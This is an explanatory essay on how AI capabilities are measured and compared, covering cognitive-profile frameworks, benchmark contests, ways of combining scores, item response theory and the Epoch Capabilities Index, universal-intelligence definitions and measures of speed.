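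The paper's protocol calls for a measure of uncertainty with every score. A badly worded prompt can lower a score, and a test meant to measure attention may measure something else. Language models also give different answers to the same question, especially on tasks with many steps. These requirements are sensible, but it is not yet clear how well the protocol works, because the paper profiles only hypothetical systems and reports no score for a real one comparable to GPT-5's 57%.

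### What the contest produced

Burnell and colleagues say that existing tests leave large gaps in learning, metacognition, attention and social cognition, and that many of the good tests are public. Google DeepMind ran a contest with Kaggle, a platform for data-science competitions, to fill the gaps. Entrants designed tests for those four faculties or for executive functions. Burnell and colleagues announced $200,000 in prizes, with $10,000 for each of the top two entries in every category and $25,000 for each of the four best overall. Entries closed on April 16, 2026.

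Turn Bench won a prize for executive functions. One of its two designers describes it in a blog post, *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*. In half of the games, the player either gathers resources by hand or spends several turns building a farm that will produce them automatically. The goal changes partway through, and a good player changes plan. Claude Haiku, an Anthropic model, once spent five days building a farm that could no longer be ready in time, and kept building even after calling this a "critical mistake".

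The other games are battles in which the player has to discover which creatures beat which. The model Qwen3-30B found a good match-up on its third turn but spent about the next ten turns rechecking worse ones. When the rules then reversed, it stuck with losing trades. All five people who tried the games found them easy.

The same designer also considered how to test metacognition. Asking a model how confident it is may reveal very little, because its stated confidence may not affect what it does. The blog post suggests making the model bet. Suppose a correct answer wins $1, a wrong answer loses $4 and declining to answer costs nothing. If the chance of being right is *p*, the expected winnings from answering are *p* − 4(1 − *p*), which is positive only when *p* is above 80%. To maximise its expected winnings, the model should answer only the questions on which it is more than 80% confident.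 If it answers 100 questions and gets 60 right, it is overconfident.

*Kaggle AGI Progress 2026* (2026) describes another executive-functions entry, which tests planning with staff rotas. Conventional software can calculate the best possible rota, so each model gets a score out of 100 for how close its rota comes to the best one. The problems range from 105 to 3,360 shifts, and the average score across all models fell from 81.5 on small problems to 28.6 on large ones.

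| Model | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100.0 | 98.9 | 53.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 97.7 | 85.4 | 31.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88.1 | 53.6 | 47.6 |

GPT-5.4 beat Claude Opus 4.6 comfortably on small and medium problems and lost clearly on large ones. A single score for "planning" may therefore be too coarse, at least for these early-2026 models. A tester choosing between them using only small problems would have picked the worse one for a large hospital.

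The nocode.tech opinion piece *AI Slop Just Won $25,000 from DeepMind* reports that one of the four grand prizes went to GAUGE, a test of whether models recognise their own uncertainty. It also reports complaints on the forum Hacker News that another winning entry was obviously AI-generated, but it doesn't identify the entry or give other evidence. A test could still be sound even if AI wrote its description.

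Turn Bench and the rota test could both be used in the first stage of the protocol, but not in the second, because neither can place a model at a human percentile. Turn Bench's five volunteers aren't a representative sample, and the rota test compares models with a perfect solution that few people could match on 3,360 shifts.

### What each framework covers

*A Definition of AGI* sets a target and lets anyone estimate how far a system is from it today. Burnell and colleagues want to find where a system is weaker than people, which takes much longer because it requires private tests and a large human sample. They criticise earlier efforts, including *A Definition of AGI*, for weak comparisons with people and incomplete coverage.

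Coverage differs most for self-directed behaviour. *A Definition of AGI* gives planning one point out of 100 and theory of mind (working out what other people believe or want) two. It has no separate heading for metacognition, although the four points for not inventing facts cover part of it. In Burnell and colleagues' profile, executive functions, social cognition and metacognition each have their own score. The profile also separates learning from memory, so failing to take in a new fact affects a different score from taking it in and later losing it. *A Definition of AGI* tests both under long-term storage. It also makes speed one of its ten abilities, while Burnell and colleagues measure speed separately.

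Both frameworks leave things out on purpose. *A Definition of AGI* excludes physical skills and touch, and its examples are in English and often about American culture. Burnell and colleagues include control of a body or robot under generation but say little about touch or smell. They have no separate faculty for creativity because people disagree so much about what makes an original idea good. They also exclude a system's tendencies, such as how readily it takes risks.

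### Abilities and fields of knowledge

Neither framework tests fields of knowledge such as law or chemistry in any depth. In *A Definition of AGI*, chemistry can earn a system at most one point out of 100. A model that knew no chemistry could still score 100%, because the two points for science go to any system that passes two of physics, chemistry and biology. Law isn't on the list, and the nearest subject is an exam in comparative government. This is deliberate, because the paper's standard is one educated person, and no one person has the combined knowledge of all educated people.

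Burnell and colleagues list legal, medical and financial knowledge only as examples of domain knowledge, a part of semantic memory, which is itself part of the memory faculty. A system could do very well on memory overall with no knowledge of law.

A mental ability applies to many fields, and work in any one field needs several abilities. Answering a question about a lease requires reading, reasoning and knowledge of property law. Two systems with equal scores for reading and reasoning would give very different advice if only one had seen a property statute. Alder reaches specialist level in six of its ten professional fields, but the ten scores in its cognitive profile would be the same whichever six they were.

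Multi-subject exams group questions by subject rather than by mental ability. *Humanity's Last Exam*, by Phan and colleagues (2025), has 2,500 expert-written questions in more than 100 subjects, with about 40% in mathematics and about 7% in chemistry. *MMLU-Pro*, by Wang and colleagues (2024), has about 12,000 multiple-choice questions in 14 subject groups, including roughly 1,100 each in law and chemistry. A tester can get a separate score for law, which neither ability framework provides.

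These exams have the opposite weakness. Their questions are separate, and most have one correct answer that a computer can check. A system could get every law question right and still forget a client's instructions by the next day, or carry on with a plan after the facts had changed. Burnell and colleagues cite *Humanity's Last Exam* as a useful test of problem solving, which is only one of the ten faculties they list.

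For a claim about knowledge domains, the list of fields should come first. Ability tests are more useful for explaining the results. If Alder fails in four fields, a profile of its abilities may suggest whether it has trouble remembering, planning or noticing its own mistakes, which its developers would fix in different ways.

### A human map for machines

The main criticism of both frameworks is that a classification of human abilities may not suit machines. Factor analysis depends on differences between people. If every adult can tell a chair from a dog, they all get the same score on a test of that skill, and identical scores can't correlate with anything. The skill therefore never shows up as a factor, even though a machine might lack it.

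Mental abilities that go together in people may not go together in machines. People who are good at pattern puzzles tend to do well on many other mental tests, but a machine trained on millions of pattern puzzles might be good at them and nothing else.

GPT-5's uneven scores are not enough to confirm this criticism. A healthy adult with full marks in mathematics would not get zero for long-term memory, as GPT-5 did, but factor analysis compares many test takers, and one system's profile doesn't settle whether abilities are correlated across hundreds of models.

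*A Definition of AGI* accepts part of the criticism. It says the link between on-the-spot reasoning and other abilities may not hold for AI, so it treats pattern puzzles as a measure of abstract reasoning alone and gives that ability no more weight than the other nine. Burnell and colleagues go further and say some human abilities are probably irrelevant to machines. They call their list a starting point and have already adapted it in places, for example by adding direct perception of text. People can only take in text through another sense, usually sight, while a language model receives it as tokens.

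A map of human abilities can also include abilities that a map drawn from machines would miss. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero for long-term storage. A factor analysis of models like these would never find that ability because their scores on it don't vary, just as a study of adults would miss the ability to recognise a chair. The paper found the gap because it started from a list of things people can do.

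These answers defend the tests as a record of what a system did, but they don't justify predictions about untested tasks. Such predictions are a large part of why these tests are useful when people take them. *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)* points out that decades of research connect people's test results with professional success, but that there is very little comparable evidence for language models. Burnell and colleagues agree that researchers still have to establish how each faculty relates to real work, and they say that anyone deploying a system should also test it on the actual job. For example, a person at the 99th percentile for reasoning would probably master a new tax form quickly, while Alder could be at the same percentile and still need 500 worked examples.

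## Combining results from many domains

A test that covers ten fields or ten abilities produces ten scores, but most people who make claims about AI want a single score. Whoever combines the scores has to decide how much each one counts and whether a high score can make up for a low one. *A Definition of AGI* gave GPT-5 scores of 9, 10, 10, 7, 4, 0, 4, 4, 6 and 3 out of 10. Three common ways of combining these scores give very different results.

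| Rule | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 27% | 57% | How much of the list does the system cover, if a point is worth the same anywhere? |
| Geometric mean | 0% | 0% | How well does it do if every ability multiplies the value of the others? |
| Minimum | 0% | 0% | How bad is its worst weakness? |

The arithmetic mean suits a user who can choose to give the system only the tasks it is good at. The minimum suits a job that needs all ten abilities, with nobody to take over the tasks the system does badly. The geometric mean is the tenth root of the ten scores multiplied together. It depends on proportional improvement, so raising a 3 to a 6 helps as much as raising a 5 to a 10.

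Both of the stricter rules show none of the progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5, because both models scored zero for memory storage. The geometric mean is also hard to trust because it changes so sharply near zero. If a more sensitive memory test had scored GPT-5 at 0.01 out of 10, its geometric mean would have risen from 0 to 31%, and a score of 0.1 would have made it 39%.

All three rules belong to one family, the *power means*:

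M = ((x₁^p + x₂^p + … + x₁₀^p) / 10)^(1/p)

Setting *p* to 1 in the generalized mean gives the arithmetic mean. As *p* falls towards 0, the result approaches the geometric mean, and as it falls towards minus infinity, the result approaches the minimum. So *p* controls how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. At *p* = 0.5, GPT-5 scores 49%. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fares Fourati, 2025) averages over a range of *p* values instead of picking one, which lowers GPT-5's score to about 24%, though that score still depends on the range.

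*A Definition of AGI* weights all domains equally to prioritise breadth, but equal weighting is also a choice. GPT-5 would score 90% (36 points out of 40) if a tester counted only knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics and reasoning, but 27% (8 out of 30) if the tester counted only the three kinds of memory. Because GPT-5's domain scores range from 0 to 10, a tester could produce any total from 0% to 100% by changing the weights.

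For a claim about knowledge domains, a count of fields is often better than a weighted score. Alder reaches specialist level in six fields out of ten, and a client can understand that without knowing any weights. However, the count doesn't show how far below that level Alder falls in the other four.

Averaging ratios is riskier still. Suppose a system drafts a contract in 15 minutes and a lawyer takes an hour, but the system needs four hours for a tax return that an accountant finishes in one. The system works at 4 times human speed on the first task and 0.25 times on the second, for an average of about 2.1. But if the ratios are inverted, the people average about 2.1 times the system's speed. Philip Fleming and John Wallace warned computer engineers about this problem in *How Not to Lie with Statistics* (1986) and recommended the geometric mean for ratios, which is 1 in both directions here.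 For a client who needs both jobs, though, total time is the right measure. If the jobs are done one after the other, the system takes four and a quarter hours and the people take two.

### Item response theory

These averages all assume that every system takes the same tests. But developers stop running old benchmarks once their models get nearly everything right, and nobody runs a 2023 model on most of the benchmarks that came out later. *Item response theory*, a statistical model that estimates the ability of test takers and the difficulty of questions from the same results, can deal with this. It came from educational testing, where students often sit different exams.

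The usual formula for the chance of a correct answer is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the test taker's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty, and *a* is the question's slope, or how sharply the chance of a correct answer rises with ability. When ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%. With a slope of 1, someone whose ability is one unit above the difficulty has a 73% chance, and someone two units below it has a 12% chance.

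The same formula can describe percentage scores on whole exams. Suppose Alder took only an easy law exam, a rival called Birch took only a hard one, and a third system, Cedar, took both. Assume a slope of 1 for both exams and set the easy exam's difficulty at 0.

| | Easy exam | Hard exam | Estimated ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | 50% | 27% | 0 |
| Alder | 73% | Not taken | 1 |
| Birch | Not taken | 62% | 1.5 |

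Cedar's 50% on the easy exam puts its ability at 0, and its 27% on the hard exam puts that exam's difficulty at 1. Alder is one unit above the easy exam and Birch is half a unit above the hard one, so Birch ranks higher despite its lower percentage. The model also predicts that Alder would get 50% on the hard exam. This comparison depends on Cedar. If its developer had trained it on questions from the hard exam, the exam would look easier than it is, and the estimate of Birch's ability would be too low.

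Item response theory has weights as well, though they are less visible. Write *x* = 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Multiplying the formula across all the questions gives the probability of a whole set of answers, and the only part of it that involves both the answers and θ is

e^(θ × (a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + …))

The estimate of ability therefore depends on a weighted count of correct answers, with the slopes as weights. If all the slopes are equal, the estimate depends only on how many answers are correct. This special case is the *Rasch model*. *AI Measurement Science*, a Stanford textbook, describes the model's reputation as "the measurement model", which comes partly from this property. If the slopes differ, the weights come from the data, and a question counts for more when it better separates strong test takers from weak ones. A client who cares mainly about leases might want different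 weights.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research group Epoch AI uses this method to combine AI benchmarks in its Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI's *Overview* describes how the index links 41 benchmarks by comparing their difficulty wherever the same models were tested on more than one, much as Cedar linked the two law exams. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the original method. Google DeepMind funded that work, and some of its safety researchers collaborated on it.

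The index uses the logistic formula, with a model's score on a whole benchmark in place of the chance of one correct answer. Epoch AI's *Methodology* illustrates the slopes with two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4 on the index's scale. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, has a slope of 0.08, and ARC-AGI, a set of grid puzzles, has a slope of 0.21. If a model's index score rises from 140 to 150, its WeirdML score should rise from 39% to 59%, and its ARC-AGI score from 25% to 72%. ARC-AGI is therefore better at separating models close to that difficulty, while WeirdML remains informative over a wider range.

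Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together with a Bayesian method, which starts from a wide range of possible values and gives more weight to combinations that would make the observed scores likely. The method uses only benchmark scores, not a model's size, release date or developer. To get an index value, a model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90%, after an adjustment that makes the benchmarks comparable. The scale has no natural units, so Epoch AI rescales it to put Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

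Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released on November 9, 2026, set a record of 174 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The previous record was 169, set by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. On a benchmark where Astra would be expected to score 50%, Fable 5.2's five-point lead gives it an expected score of 60% if the slope is 0.08 and 74% if it is 0.21.

Progress on the index has also sped up. *Reasoning models*, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer, appeared in September 2024. Since then the leading score has risen by 14 points a year, according to Epoch AI, compared with 6 points a year for other models. OpenAI's o1-mini scored about 137 that month. At 14 points a year, the leading score would have reached about 167 by November 2026, and Fable 5.2 is roughly seven points above that simple projection. Bogaart and colleagues also place it above the earlier trend,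 but warn that it is a single data point.

#### How certain the numbers are

Epoch AI gives a range with each value. For o1-mini, the 90% interval ran from 133 to 138. In November 2026, Epoch AI moved to a Bayesian method because it gives better-justified ranges and allows direct comparisons between models (Barry, 2026, *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*). GPT-6 Astra has a 72% probability of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 and a 99% probability of being more capable than Claude Fable 5.1. A ranking would place Astra above both models without showing that the first comparison is much less certain.

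"More capable" means only a higher value on this index, given its formula and benchmarks. The intervals don't account for the possibility that the formula is wrong. Values also change when new results arrive, because Epoch AI recalculates them all together. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, puts Astra at 166, three points below the November figure. That drop is more than half of the gap between Astra and Fable 5.2. The change of method shifted stronger models' values by only about one point on average, so new benchmark results may account for much of the rest of the drop.

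Uncertainty grows when a system gets almost everything right. *A benchmark is a sensor* gives an example using FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In its simplified model, a score of 50% on the hardest tier puts a system at 161.6 ± 0.75 on the index, and a score of 95% puts it at 176 ± 4.

Perfect scores are a bigger problem because no finite ability gives a 100% chance of success under the logistic formula. Epoch AI therefore changes scores of 100% to 99.9% before fitting. Tim H (2026) objects in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that the choice of cut-off affects the results. The cut-off could matter because, on a benchmark with a slope of 0.21, a score of 99.9% taken alone implies a capability 33 points above the difficulty, while 99% implies 22 points. Scores on other benchmarks will moderate the estimate, but an arbitrary cut-off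 shouldn't have much influence on who ranks first.

Sources also disagree about what a point means. Epoch AI describes the scale as linear, so a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* replies that the modelling assumptions dictate the intervals, as they do with IQ. This objection seems right. If someone stretched the top half of the scale to twice its length and adjusted the curves to match, the new scale would fit every benchmark score equally well and keep every model in the same order. Only the assumption that the curves are logistic rules this out, and that assumption is one of convenience. Claims that progress has sped up are therefore weaker than claims about which model is ahead, although Epoch AI has one outside check. When it launched the index, a five-point gain corresponded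 to roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon. That horizon is the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

#### Which domains count

A general index reflects only the domains it includes, and this one contains almost no cyber security tests. Epoch AI added 34 to build a separate cyber index. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* also gives separate values for mathematics and software engineering. In Lee's comparison, GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall, 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering. Claude Fable 5.1 scored lower overall, at 164, but higher in software engineering, at 167. There is no separate value for law, medicine or tax.

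These domain values can't show which field is improving fastest, because Epoch AI scales them all to rise at the same overall pace as the general index. If a model has a general value of 155 and a mathematics value of 160, its mathematics results are typical of a model with a general value of 160. The five-point difference doesn't measure the model's ability in mathematics relative to its ability in software.

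Other composites rank the same models differently. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) puts Fable 5.2 first and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra second. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) puts Astra first. The GDPx benchmark has 206 tasks in 11 domains where Kan and colleagues expect the best models to be most valuable, including chip design, finance and law. They deliberately left out government and real estate. They also call Astra bad at software engineering, so a version of GDPx with more software tasks might well have a different winner. Both rankings are valid because they measure performance on different work.

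Epoch AI acknowledges several other limits. Developers can train for particular benchmarks, and makers of open-weight models (those anyone can download) seem to do this more, which may make their models look better than they are. Companies may also publish only their best results, though Epoch AI reduces this problem by running tests itself and using independent leaderboards. A highly specialised system may get a low value even if it is excellent at its job.

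For a claim about superhuman ability, the index's biggest limitation is that it has no human baseline. Its two fixed points are both AI models, so a score of 174 can't be called above or below human level until someone places people on the scale. That would be difficult even with a good sample, because the index assumes the same order of difficulty for everyone. Some tests are trivial for people but very hard for machines, and others are the opposite, so no single difficulty number can fit both. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) provides a more direct comparison by testing six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met Epoch AI's standard for an employee.

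### The general factor in AI models

An index like this would be easier to defend if AI models had something like the general factor in human mental tests. David Ilić and Gilles Gignac looked for one in *Evidence of Interrelated Cognitive-like Capabilities in Large Language Models* (2024) by analysing how 591 language models did on 12 tests of reasoning, knowledge, reading and mathematics. Models that did well on one test tended to do well on the rest, and a general factor fitted the results. They also found a narrower factor for knowledge and reading combined. Larger models scored higher on both factors, with diminishing returns.

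Later work mostly supports the finding that one dimension explains much of the variation in models' scores. *metabench* (Kipnis, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025) used results from more than 5,000 models to shorten six popular benchmarks to less than 3% of their combined length. A single factor extracted from the shortened tests ranked models in nearly the same order as their total scores on the full tests, with a rank correlation of 0.94. *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (Greg Burnham, Epoch AI, 2025) describes a second pattern. After allowing for general capability, some models did relatively well at long tasks with tools and relatively badly at vision and mathematics. The pattern is named "Claudiness" because Anthropic's Claude models showed it most clearly. Lee's 2026 figures for Astra and Fable 5.1 also show that models close together on the general scale can rank in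 a different order in particular fields.

Both findings can be true at once. Suppose each model's score in law is its general level plus a part specific to law, and likewise for chemistry. If the general level has a standard deviation of 10 points across all models and each specific part has a standard deviation of 4, the correlation between law and chemistry is 10² / (10² + 4²), or 0.86. Among the leading models, general levels vary much less. If their standard deviation is 3 points, the correlation falls to 3² / (3² + 4²), or 0.36. A general factor is therefore very useful for distinguishing a leading model from a weak one, but much less useful for choosing between two leading models in law.

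#### One ability or a common cause?

Scores in different domains can correlate across models even if no single ability underlies them. Larger models are usually trained on more text, which includes more law and more chemistry. Suppose model size correlates at 0.8 with both law and chemistry scores, and the scores have nothing else in common. They will then correlate at 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 across all models, but at zero among models of the same size. A factor analysis that doesn't control for size would show a strong general factor.

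Release date can also make scores on unrelated tasks rise together, because newer models have better data, better training methods and more computing power. Burnham suggests that developers may also work on all the well-known benchmarks at the same time, which would raise scores together even if learning one skill did nothing for the others.

Many of the models on public leaderboards are modified copies of a few originals, such as Meta's Llama models. If an original was good at both law and chemistry, most of its copies will be too, so treating fifty copies as fifty independent test takers makes the evidence that the two skills are correlated look stronger than it is.

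Psychologists have argued about a similar problem for over a century. In 1916 Godfrey Thomson showed that scores on different tests can correlate even if there is no general ability, as long as each test draws on many small skills and the tests share some of them. If two tests each use 100 independent, equally important skills and have 60 in common, their scores will correlate at 0.6.

Ilić and Gignac leave open whether their factor reflects intelligence or mainly achievement, meaning what the models have learned from training. Comparing models of similar size, age and origin would help, and an experiment would help more. A developer could train one copy of a model on extra chemistry and another on an equal amount of random text, then test both on law. If chemistry training reliably improved performance in law and many other skills, a shared ability would look more plausible.

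The cause of the general factor matters when a tester wants to skip domains. If Alder has done well in six fields, a general factor offers some reason to expect a good result in a seventh. But that expectation is based on how developers have built models so far. If Alder's developer trained it mainly on those six fields, the pattern could fail to hold without the tester noticing.

### Predicting success from what a task demands

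*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) takes a different approach to untested tasks. Its method, ADeLe ("annotated demand levels"), rates what each question requires before any model's results are considered. It has 18 scales, each running from 0 for no demand to 5 and above for very high demand. Eleven cover abilities such as attention, logical reasoning, working out what other people think, and judging what one does and doesn't know. Five cover broad areas of knowledge, and the other two cover how unusual the question is and how much work it involves.

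Each scale has a written guide with examples for every level. Zhou and colleagues had the language model GPT-4o use these guides to rate about 16,000 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. They then tested 15 language models on the questions. For each ability, they plotted each model's success rate against the level of demand and fitted a logistic curve. The model's ability is the level at which it succeeds half the time. This method is close to item response theory, except that the difficulty comes from a description of the question rather than from the pattern of right and wrong answers.

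Suppose Alder has an ability of 4.2 in logical reasoning and 2.5 in the relevant kind of knowledge. It should be fairly likely to answer a question that demands 3 in reasoning and 2 in knowledge. It will probably fail one that demands 2 in reasoning and 4 in knowledge, however well it reasons. Averaging the two abilities, and the two demands of each question, would make the questions look about equally suitable, because their demands average 2.5 and 3. To predict results on new questions, Zhou and colleagues trained a separate program on all the demand ratings together.

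Its predictions were right about 88% of the time for models including GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. It also did better than programs trained on the text of the questions, especially on tasks and benchmarks they had not seen. The 88% is hard to judge without a baseline, because if a model answers 80% of questions correctly, a program that always predicts success will be right 80% of the time. The comparison with other programs is stronger evidence than the 88% alone.

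The ratings also reveal problems with existing benchmarks. Civil service exam questions meant to test logical reasoning also required specialist knowledge and metacognition. TimeQA, a test of reasoning about time, contained mostly moderately difficult questions, so it couldn't measure very weak or very strong models well.

ADeLe measures only five kinds of knowledge, which are too few to separate ten professions, so a model with medical knowledge but no legal knowledge could look average at both. A language model also rates what each question requires, and its ratings might be wrong in fields where it lacks knowledge. A tester could add a scale for each profession and have specialists check the ratings. ADeLe still seems better than a general index for predicting whether a system can do a particular job, because it scores abilities separately and a tester can then consider the ones that matter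 for that job.

### An average over every environment

All the methods so far start with a list of tests that somebody chose. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter tried to avoid choosing in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They define intelligence informally as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and formally as

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent's rule for choosing an action given everything that has happened so far. Each μ is an environment, such as a game of chess, a maze or a simulated law office, that receives the agent's actions and sends back observations and rewards. The sum Σ runs over every environment that a computer program could produce and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in μ.

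Each environment is weighted by 2^(−K(μ)), where K(μ) is its *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. An environment with a three-bit program has a weight of 1/8, and one with a ten-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024. This is a mathematical form of Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations. It also keeps the total finite. If no program is the beginning of another, the weights add up to at most 1, so the score can't exceed 1 either.

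The length of the shortest program depends on the programming language, or in theoretical terms, on the *reference machine* that runs it. Suppose one agent has expected rewards of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1 in three environments, and another has 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 in the same environments.

| Reference machine | Program lengths in bits | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 5, 10 | 0.119 | 0.088 |
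| B | 6, 3, 10 | 0.039 | 0.109 |

The first agent is more intelligent on machine A, and the second on machine B, although neither agent has changed. The second agent is far better in the third environment, but that adds less than 0.001 to its score on either machine.

The choice of universal machine can greatly change the weight given to an environment. Defenders of Kolmogorov complexity usually answer complaints about this choice by pointing out that one universal machine can run a translator for another, so program lengths differ by at most the length of the translator, however complicated the environment. That difference is relatively small when the programs are very long. But the lengths are exponents here, so a 100-bit translator would allow a weight to change by a factor of up to 2^100, or about 10^30.

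Jan Leike and Hutter himself turned this into a serious objection in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015). For any computable agent, however foolish, there is a reference machine that gives nearly all the weight to an environment that rewards only behavior identical to that agent's. An agent that ever does anything else gets no reward from then on. Under that machine, the foolish agent scores close to the highest possible intelligence, and a sensible one that explores its surroundings scores very low. Leike and Hutter conclude that intelligence in Legg and Hutter's sense is entirely subjective, because it depends on the choice of reference machine.

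Nobody would choose that machine in good faith, and a tester could require a simple, natural one instead. Legg and Joel Veness did roughly this in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011). They picked a very small programming language, generated random programs in it as environments, and found that more sophisticated learning programs generally scored higher, which shows that a reasonable choice of machine can give reasonable results. But "natural" is a judgement, so anyone using Legg and Hutter's formula still chooses the weights by choosing the machine.

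Legg and Hutter's formula is about as exact as a definition can be, but nobody can calculate it for a real system. No program can calculate K for every environment, because no general method can prove that a shorter program doesn't exist. The formula also leaves out how much training an agent had beforehand, which is central to François Chollet's definition of intelligence. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (Chen, 2026) compares six definitions, including intelligence as reward maximisation, and treats testability as one sign that a definition will be useful to science. Chen prefers a definition based on predicting the future and benefiting from the predictions.

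### Putting time into the measure

Legg and Hutter's formula also doesn't measure speed. The agent and the environment take turns, and the environment waits as long as the agent needs. An agent that took a thousand years over each move would get the same score as one that made the same moves in a second each.

José Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe tried to fix this in *Measuring Universal Intelligence* (2010) with a test meant for any system, however intelligent or fast. They call it an "anytime" test because the tester can stop it at any moment and still get a score, though the score is more reliable the longer the test runs.

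The test uses a finite sample of environments in place of the infinite sum. It measures an environment's complexity by both the length and the running time of its program, which makes the complexity computable and excludes environments that never respond. The test uses only balanced environments, in which rewards can be negative and an agent acting at random has an expected total reward of zero. It starts with very simple environments and short sessions. The sessions then get longer, and the environments get harder when the agent does well and easier when it does badly.

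Real time matters because each session lasts for a fixed period, however many moves the agent makes. Suppose an agent gets no reward until it discovers the pattern in an environment, then gets full reward for the rest of the session. Its score is its average reward over the session. Alder needs 100 moves to discover the pattern but takes one second per move, while Birch needs only 20 moves but takes a minute per move.

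| Session length | Alder's score | Birch's score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 0.83 | 0 |
| 10 hours | 0.997 | 0.967 |

Birch makes only ten moves in ten minutes and never finds the pattern, but over ten hours it almost matches Alder. Someone who saw only the short session would conclude that Birch can't do the task, even though it needs only a fifth as many moves as Alder to learn it.

So a score that includes time needs a stated session length, and it still mixes two of the quantities in a claim about superhuman speed, latency per move (lower for Alder) and learning efficiency (better for Birch). Hernández-Orallo and Dowe had good reason to combine them, since they wanted one measure of intelligence for everything from animals to machines. A tester checking a specific claim should report the two separately.

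An early trial of a simplified version had discouraging results. *Comparing Humans and AI Agents* (Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues, 2011) tested people and Q-learning, a basic learning algorithm from 1989, in the same small environments. The algorithm scored about as well as the people. Nobody thinks Q-learning has the general ability of a person, so the most likely explanation is that the environments were too simple and too unlike ordinary life for people to use most of what they know.

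## Measuring speed

A tester timing an AI system has to decide what to measure. *Tokens per second* is the rate at which the model writes, regardless of the answer. *Latency* is the time until the first finished answer arrives, so it also depends on how much the model writes, including reasoning the user may never see. (Engineers sometimes use "latency" for the wait until the first word appears, which can be much shorter.) *Time to an accepted result* runs until someone has checked an answer and found it good enough, so it includes failed attempts. *Project time* covers the whole job, including meetings, approvals and anything else the system doesn't do.

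Suppose Alder, which normally takes three hours to answer a client's question, also has a fast mode that writes 100 tokens per second. It needs about 12,000 tokens per question, most of them for reasoning, so each answer takes two minutes. Reviewers accept half of these answers. A specialist types about 40 words a minute, or 0.9 tokens per second, and takes an hour per answer, and reviewers accept 80% of the specialist's answers. Reviewers take half an hour to check each answer, and the rest of the client's case takes six hours whether Alder or the specialist answers the question.

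| Measure | Alder's fast mode | Specialist | Alder's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 100 | 0.9 | 110 times |
| Latency | 2 minutes | 60 minutes | 30 times |
| Time to an accepted result | 64 minutes | 113 minutes | 1.8 times |
| Project time | 7 hours 4 minutes | 7 hours 53 minutes | 1.1 times |

The third row assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, independently of the others. The average number of attempts is then 1 divided by that chance, which is 2 for Alder and 1.25 for the specialist. Each of Alder's attempts takes 32 minutes including the check, and each of the specialist's takes 90.

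Alder's makers could truthfully advertise any of the four ratios, but the client will mostly notice the last two. Tokens per second is useful to engineers but a poor way to compare systems, because a model that generates tokens twice as fast and needs three times as many takes longer to answer.

Assuming that attempts are independent favors the machine. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, on tasks that take a skilled person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If Alder is similar, it will never answer some questions acceptably however often it tries, and a person will have to take over. If a system never meets the required standard, as in Hong's test of six models on real work, its time to an accepted result is undefined.

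### Speed tests and power tests

Psychologists faced a version of this problem long before AI. In *Theory of Mental Tests* (1950), Harold Gulliksen distinguished pure speed tests from pure power tests. The questions in a speed test are so easy that nobody would get them wrong, and the score is how many a person finishes in the time allowed. Copying symbols for two minutes is close to a pure speed test. In a power test, the questions get harder and people have as long as they need, so the score depends on how hard a question they can answer. Most school exams measure both speed and power.

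A pocket calculator beats everyone on a speed test of arithmetic, but that is little evidence of how it would do on a power test in mathematics. The same caution applies to a language model that summarizes a page in a second. Claims about superhuman speed usually concern hard work, where people and machines both make mistakes and can often make fewer by taking longer.

This is the *speed–accuracy trade-off*. Psychologists can measure it by telling people to answer the moment they hear a signal, then varying how long the signal takes to come. In a 1977 review, Wayne Wickelgren described the usual result as a curve that starts at the level of guessing and rises quickly before levelling off:

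accuracy = λ(1 − e^(−β(t − δ)))

Here *t* is the time allowed, δ is the time before accuracy starts to rise, β is how fast it rises, and λ is the level it approaches when time is unlimited. Accuracy is measured above the level that guessing would achieve.

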